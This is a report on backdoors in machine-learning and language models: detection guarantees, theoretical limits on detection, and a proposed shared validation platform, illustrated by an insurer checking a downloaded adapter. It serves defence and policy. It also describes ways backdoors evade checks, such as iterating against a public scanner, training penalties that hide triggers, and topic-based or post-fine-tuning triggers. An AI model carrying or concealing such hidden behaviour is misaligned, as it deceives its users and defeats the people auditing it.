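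A simpler defence from the 2022 paper runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger or corrupt the answers to all inputs around a chosen target.

Buyers can also try to prevent the tampering. Some attacks in the 2022 paper stay hidden even when the buyer can inspect the model's weights, but they change only the random numbers used in training. A buyer could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training program with them. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training, and the proof doesn't help a buyer who also relies on the firm to design the training.

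### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for image classifiers that is guaranteed to raise an alarm if a backdoor meets specific conditions. The detector makes 1,024 noisy copies of one image from each class and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each label. It then averages each label's share across the images and keeps the largest average. If a backdoor has a faint trigger that still works under noise, the model tends to assign noisy images to the attacker's class even without the trigger, which raises this number. To set the alarm threshold, the defender trains clean models on a small dataset.

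The alarm is guaranteed if

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any image, measured as the distance between the image's pixel values with and without the trigger, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. For each triggered image, some share of the noisy copies still get the attacker's label, and the trigger's robustness $\pi$ is the lowest such share. The threshold is $s$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 0.4$, a trigger with $\pi = 0.9$ is certain to set off the alarm if it changes the images by less than 1.53. If $\pi$ is 0.7, the limit falls to 0.78.

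The guarantee covers only attacks with a single trigger and a single target class. It also comes with an upper bound on the false positive rate, which depends on how many of the clean reference models the defender discards as outliers. At the setting that detected the most backdoors, this bound approaches 24% as the number of reference models grows. The measured rate was 25% on CIFAR-10 and zero on two other datasets.

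For faint random triggers, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 40% on a harder dataset. For small squares like the one in the original road-sign experiment, the detector caught 75% of backdoors on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covered only 25%. Triggers that subtly warp the image escaped both the detector and the guarantee.

A buyer doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they can't check whether it meets the detector's conditions. A negative result rules out only backdoors whose triggers are faint and robust enough. This is compatible with the undetectability theorems, because a backdoor that no efficient test can find must fail at least one of the detector's conditions.

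### When defence is as easy as learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who must decide whether a given input is a trigger. In their game, the attacker starts with a function $f$, and an input $x^*$ is picked at random as the trigger. The attacker then makes a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide it too easily.

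With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning, if it is better than a coin toss, is

$$1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)$$

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor.

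The defender wins by sampling the model's answers to random inputs, using them to make several predictions of its answer to the suspicious input, and raising an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the actual answer. A rare backdoor is easier to catch this way because it corrupts fewer of the samples, whereas in ordinary testing rarity makes a backdoor harder to find.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with realistic computing power can efficiently defend any class of models that is efficient to learn. They also found a fast defence for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. But for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, no efficient defence exists if secure obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so these results don't guarantee an efficient defence for them in general. The networks that training produces may be easier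 to defend, but the theorems don't establish whether they are.

### Gaps that need no cryptography

An attacker can also avoid inspection without any advanced mathematics.

- **Topics and situations.** As with the Harry Potter model, the trigger can be a subject instead of a fixed phrase. It can also be a sign that the model is in real use.
- **Constant loyalties.** A model can slightly favour one company or politician in every conversation. Methods that look for a difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour will find none.
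- **Later changes.** A model can behave normally until its user fine-tunes it or compresses it by rounding the weights. The buyer therefore needs to scan the version that will actually run, as well as the one the supplier delivered.
- **Memory and tools.** An agent can pick up harmful instructions from its saved notes or from the description of a tool it uses. Its weights may be clean, so even a perfect scan of them would miss the problem.

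### Three claims about testing

People sometimes treat these results as proof that testing is pointless, but the evidence supports only weaker claims.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can find every backdoor. This applies to any classifier when the inspector can only query the model, but when the inspector has the weights, the firmest proofs cover only unusual kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, but a scanner can still find many others, so their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too strong.

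The claim that current tests miss some backdoors needs no assumptions, because researchers have measured the misses on models they had backdoored themselves.

Testing is still useful, because scanners have found many planted backdoors and *CBD* is guaranteed to detect those that meet its conditions. The undetectability theorems assume an attacker who controls the weights or the training process. Someone who only adds poisoned pages to a web dataset has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poisoning by outside data contributors than against a backdoor planted by the supplier who trained the model.

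## Validation platforms: what they would do, the case for them and the objections

Running every useful check on a model requires several pieces of research software, a collection of reference models and a lot of computing power. A validation platform would offer these as a shared service, separate from the tools that people use to label data or train models. Parts of such a platform exist, but buyers still have to assemble most of it themselves.

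### The argument for a separate platform

Data-labelling software typically records how often labellers agree and how many items they finish in an hour. Development software records a model's error during training and its accuracy on held-out examples. A backdoor can leave all these figures looking normal. A few deliberate mislabels barely change an agreement score, and software that automatically keeps the most accurate version of a model would have kept the road-sign network with the flower trigger, which was more accurate than the clean one.

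This argument is based on what the tools are for rather than on a study comparing them. It also doesn't prove that buyers need a separate product, since a labelling company could add a search for poisoned examples to its own software.

Cost is a better reason to share. Many checks on weights need a set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Besides TrojAI's official models, Reese and colleagues list 28,235 that the testers trained but left out, because they were surplus or did not meet the accuracy criteria. If a reference set costs $R$ and scanning one model costs $s$, then $n$ buyers pay

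$$n(R+s) \text{ separately, or } R+ns \text{ together}$$

If the reference set takes 2,000 hours to build on a graphics processor and each scan takes five, fifty buyers working alone would use 100,250 hours. Sharing one reference set would cut this to 2,250. The saving depends on the buyers using models from the same family, so it would be large for popular base models and small for unusual ones.

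The US Defense Department is an example of what happens without sharing. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the department's testing as "quite fragmented", with programmes writing their own tools and little assurance that these will work together. Kitware is a contractor on the department's effort to fix this, so it has an interest in reporting a problem.

A platform could also trace a suspicious behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than finding all the poisoned examples in a dataset, because the checker knows what to look for and the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. They recommend combining audits of the training data with inspection of the model's internals. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game provides some support for this approach, since the only team that failed had no access to the training data.

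The last part of the argument is that whoever tests a model should be independent of its builder. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. A red team, which attacks its own side's systems, can work inside the organisation that built the model, so they are only partly calling for an outside service. Reese was more specific in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. He hoped that some organisation would become a sort of "Underwriters Lab" (the US company that tests electrical goods) for AI models, and that government buyers would use it to assess what industry offers them.

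The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, wants the Defense Department to rely less on vendor-led tests, test models before awarding contracts and keep the results in a shared repository. Susceptibility to data poisoning is one of many things the Federation proposes measuring.

None of these sources argues for a platform that deals only with backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne want protections against tampering to be part of general AI security standards, because competing standards would leave industry with fragmented requirements. Their argument weighs against a separate backdoor certificate, but a specialist laboratory could still test for backdoors and pass its results to a wider security review.

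### The parts and their order

A model could pass through the platform in seven stages, with the cheapest checks first:

1. **Intake.** The platform records the hash of every file, the supplier, the claimed base model and any missing records.
2. **File checks.** It scans for code, compares the chat template with the original and looks for data hidden after the weights.
3. **Matching.** It identifies the base model, finds suitable reference models and looks up earlier results for the same files.
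4. **Quick checks.** It compares the weights and ordinary outputs with those of the base.
5. **Slow checks.** It runs trigger searches on every model that the quick checks flagged, and on a random sample of the others.
6. **Confirmation.** It tests each candidate trigger on new inputs and, if the supplier provides the training data, searches that too.
7. **Report and storage.** It sends the buyer the results and keeps the files for later scans.

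The random sample in the fifth stage is meant to reveal mistakes in the fourth. If a trigger search finds backdoors in models that passed the quick checks, the threshold for flagging is too high.

TrojAI's test system is a useful example of how to build a validation platform. NIST ran each team's detector offline in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and graphics processor, to protect its own systems from the detector. A commercial platform would also have to protect itself from the submitted models, especially agents that can run commands.

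NIST also required official entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models. A platform should copy this rule so that, when a developer releases a new base model, its operators could refit their scanners without asking the original researchers to rewrite them.

The final report needs to make sense to someone who has never seen a recovered trigger. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a tool that takes a trigger recovered from an image classifier, describes it in words and redraws it to look more natural. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the real triggers from lists of eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain filter, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing. The report should therefore include the original candidate trigger and its measured effect alongside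 any redrawn picture.

### A downloaded model with an adapter

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to draft replies to customers' emails. The insurer downloads a base model with 8 billion weights from an established developer, and an adapter from a three-month-old account. The table shows how the platform would check both, using invented results.

| Check | Access needed | Output | Decision |
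|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | The files and the developer's signed manifest | The base matches; the adapter has no signature | Reuse an earlier clean scan of this base; examine the adapter in full |
| File scan | The files | No code, and an unaltered chat template | Load the model on an isolated machine |
| Adapter weights | The adapter, plus 400 clean adapters for the same base | More concentrated than 97% of the clean adapters | Run a trigger search |
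| Comparison of outputs | Ability to run the base with and without the adapter | The adapter slightly favours an unfamiliar web address | Treat the address as a possible target |
| Trigger search | All the weights and several hours of computing | The phrase "spring renewal" seems to produce the address | Test the phrase on new emails |
| Confirmation | Ability to run the base with and without the adapter | The address appears in 172 of 200 replies with the phrase, but in none with random phrases or from the base alone | Reject the adapter and keep the base |
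| Data search | The adapter's training examples | The supplier does not answer | Record the origin as unknown; scan the account's other adapters |

The weight check would have been a poor reason to reject the adapter. Suppose 1% of adapters from new accounts have backdoors, and this check flags 85% of those and 3% of clean ones. A flagged adapter then has only about a 22% chance of having a backdoor, though that is enough to justify a few hours of searching. Out of 1,000 such adapters, the check would send about 38 to the slow search, including 8 or 9 with backdoors. It would pass one or two backdoored adapters, which only the random sample could catch.

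If the trigger search had found nothing, the insurer would have known that the adapter looked odd but not why. The right decision would then depend on what the model was used for. An employee who read every draft before sending it would probably notice a strange link. If the model could approve claims by itself, the insurer would do better to train its own adapter on the base model it had already checked.

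With only online access to the finished model, the insurer could have done little more than send it test emails.

### What exists now

TrojAI's test system evaluated detectors of learned backdoors on models that NIST already knew to be clean or backdoored. A buyer could not submit an unfamiliar model to find out whether it had a backdoor.

Mithridatium, an open-source program from Saint Louis University, does give verdicts. As Oluwategbe, in *Building Mithridatium*, explains, the user supplies an image classifier and chooses one of four published methods:

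- **FreeEagle** needs the weights but no images, and looks for a class with an unusually strong influence inside the network.
- **MMBD** creates artificial inputs and checks whether one class dominates the answers.
- **AEVA** needs only the model's answers, but it sends so many queries that it can be very slow.
- **STRIP** blends an image with others and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable, as it might if a trigger were controlling it.

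STRIP needs an image that contains the trigger, so a buyer who has only clean images will probably find little with it. The developers also got misleading results when they took a model trained on one kind of photograph and tested it on images from a different dataset. A platform would have to match the test images to each model, or at least warn the buyer when it can't. Oluwategbe gives no detection rates or false positive rates for the program.

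NIST's Dioptra is software for running experiments on AI models. *Motivation*, part of its documentation, explains that researchers can repeat a test with different datasets, models, attacks and defences, and discusses poisoning as one of the attacks. NIST also lists buyers and outside auditors among the intended users, but they would have to choose or write the backdoor check themselves.

The Defense Department's test tools come from a programme called JATIC. According to *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation by the department's digital and AI office, the programme covers only model testing and began with image classifiers and object detectors. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes one of the tools, HEART, which IBM adapted from its open-source toolbox to measure how well models perform under attack. Most such tests look for inputs that fool a clean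 model, so a backdoored one may do just as well on them.

Cisco sells a validation service that scans models, data and files for threats such as malicious code. It can start automatically when a customer adds a model to its registry. The service also sends each model automatically generated prompts in 200 categories. Cisco's description lists data poisoning among the weaknesses these prompts can reveal, but prompts that lack a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to activate it. The description does not mention searching for triggers or inspecting weights.

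| Tool or service | Does it look for learned backdoors? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI test system | Yes | Measuring how well detectors work |
| Mithridatium | Yes, in image classifiers | Scanning a model the user supplies |
| Dioptra | Only if the user sets up such a test | Repeatable experiments on attacks and defences |
| JATIC tools | Not as their main purpose | Measuring performance and robustness |
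| Scanning by model-sharing sites | No | Finding malware and unsafe code in files |
| Cisco's validation service | No method described | Finding malicious files and unsafe answers |

To check a language model for backdoors, a buyer therefore has to use research methods such as BAIT or Microsoft's scanner instead of these services. Each of these methods covers only some of the stages above.

### Recommendations and audit duties

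MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue includes poisoned training data and tampered models, and its suggested defences include testing models for backdoor triggers. Buyers and auditors can use it as a common list of threats to put in a contract, but they still have to choose the test and decide what result is good enough.

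Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the think tank IAPS, recommend that the US government take four actions. One is to run a series of exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI developers' systems while private security firms try to poison models on separate test equipment. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which government hackers used publicly available tools to expose weak defences across military networks. The new exercises would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

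The other recommendations are voluntary security standards from NIST, a centre where developers and agencies would share information about attacks, and new research programmes, including one on detecting tampered models that would build on TrojAI. These would give a validation platform realistic attacks to test against and better methods to run, but they would not create one.

Outside audits are closer to happening. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to supervise everyone. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and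 chemical risks and unintended hacking.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

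Mascellino's account of the accord mentions neither backdoors nor data poisoning. An auditor could treat a hidden rule as a failure of alignment, which the accord does cover. But the auditor assesses the company's own controls, so if a company has no control against backdoors, the auditor may have nothing to examine. The plans due in December and the standards due in January are the obvious places to settle whether audits cover backdoors. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force behind the deadlines and oversees IARPA, so the officials involved can readily draw on TrojAI's experience.

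Even thorough audits of these six companies would not cover the adapter in the insurer's case, because its publisher never signed the accord. Most of the people who upload models to public sites did not sign it either.

US government testing also has a different focus. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often submit versions with reduced safety guardrails so that testers can look for dangerous abilities such as automating cyberattacks. Such versions are suitable for measuring what a model can do, but a backdoor check needs the exact version that customers will use.

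### Attackers can use the scanner too

An attacker could submit a backdoored model to a public scanner, adjust the training if it raises an alarm, and try again until the model gets a clean report. Khilar's experiments showed that adding one penalty to the training can be enough to hide a trigger from a known detection method.

For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the details of data filters secret and dividing the work so that few people know the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. A platform could similarly keep its thresholds and some of its reference models private. It could also limit submissions and require a named contact from a real institution, as NIST did for TrojAI.

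These measures protect only what the platform holds back, so attackers can still practise privately against published methods such as Mithridatium's. Too much secrecy would also prevent buyers from judging whether the scanners work. A reasonable compromise is to have another organisation keep the test models secret and to publish the scanners' error rates on them. Scanning again later with newer methods also helps, because an attacker can't practise against a method that nobody has invented yet.

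A central platform would be a target. An insider who replaced a scanner with a weaker one could let backdoored models through to every customer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters by regularly submitting items known to be bad and investigating if any pass. The same test would work for a platform's scanners.

### The trouble with certificates

Buyers may treat a clean report as proof of safety, and sellers may encourage them to. Cisco, for example, advertises its service with the line "Trust that your models are safe and secure", but a file scan and a set of test prompts cannot establish this.

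The comparison with Underwriters Laboratories also has a weakness. A fault in a toaster is usually an accident that the manufacturer would like to know about, whereas someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to pass the test. A model's certificate is therefore likely to lose value faster than a toaster's, as attackers learn what the test covers.

A platform can reduce the problem by avoiding one-word verdicts. Its report could be dated, cover only one exact version of the model, identified by its hash, and describe the result like this: "We found no fixed trigger phrase. Our search finds 80% of such triggers in hidden test models of the same family. We did not test for triggers based on topic or writing style." Some buyers will still read only the first sentence. This does the most harm when they also stop monitoring the model or give it more permissions, so the report should list the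 safeguards that are still needed.

### When builders keep their data private

Many builders will refuse to hand over training data that is confidential, personal or commercially valuable. Without that data, the platform could still check files, compare weights and search for triggers.

A builder might agree to run the platform's search program on its own computers and send back only the suspicious examples, but the builder could cheat by searching a cleaned copy of the dataset. If an outsider has held a hash of the dataset since training began, the platform can confirm that the copy has not changed since then. Proving that the builder trained on that dataset is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne say that checking a model's integrity during training needs more research.

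Large customers have some leverage because they can make access to records a condition of sale. Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing exemptions from competition law may not protect developers that share information about poisoning attacks with one another, and they want the government to create an explicit exemption.

### One scanner for many kinds of model

Reese and colleagues found that a method that works on images often fails on text, and that moving to a new kind of model took the TrojAI teams a lot of work. Detectors can also do worse on weaker backdoors. The official tests included only backdoors that worked reliably, so the researchers later tried the detectors on weaker ones. For question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was under 0.05. For language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst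 case did about as well as guessing.

This is a good argument against using one scanner for every model, but a weaker one against a platform that keeps different scanners for different families of model and measures each one separately. The National Academies recommend simulating a backdoor attack to test whether a system's run-time monitor notices it. A platform could test scanners in the same way, by fine-tuning copies of the buyer's base model to contain known backdoors and counting how many the scanner finds. If it found the backdoor in all of 20 copies, and the results were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that its detection rate was at least 86%. That figure would apply only to the kinds of backdoor they had planted. Making 20 copies of a large model is expensive, though several buyers could share them. If the scanner misses most of the planted backdoors, the platform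 should report that it cannot assess the model, which is more useful than reporting that no backdoor was found.

### Who gains from an alarm

A company that sells protection does better when customers are worried, so it has an incentive to report problems. Cisco's service both finds weaknesses in a model and generates guardrails for them, which are filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A certifier paid by model builders would have the opposite incentive, because builders would prefer one that rarely fails anyone.

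TrojAI avoided the worst of this by having separate teams build the detectors and NIST score them. A commercial platform could charge the same fee whatever the result and let an outside body measure both its missed backdoors and its false alarms. Customers can check a positive finding more directly by hiring someone else to repeat the confirmation test, if the platform gives them the candidate trigger, the test prompts and the hash of the model.
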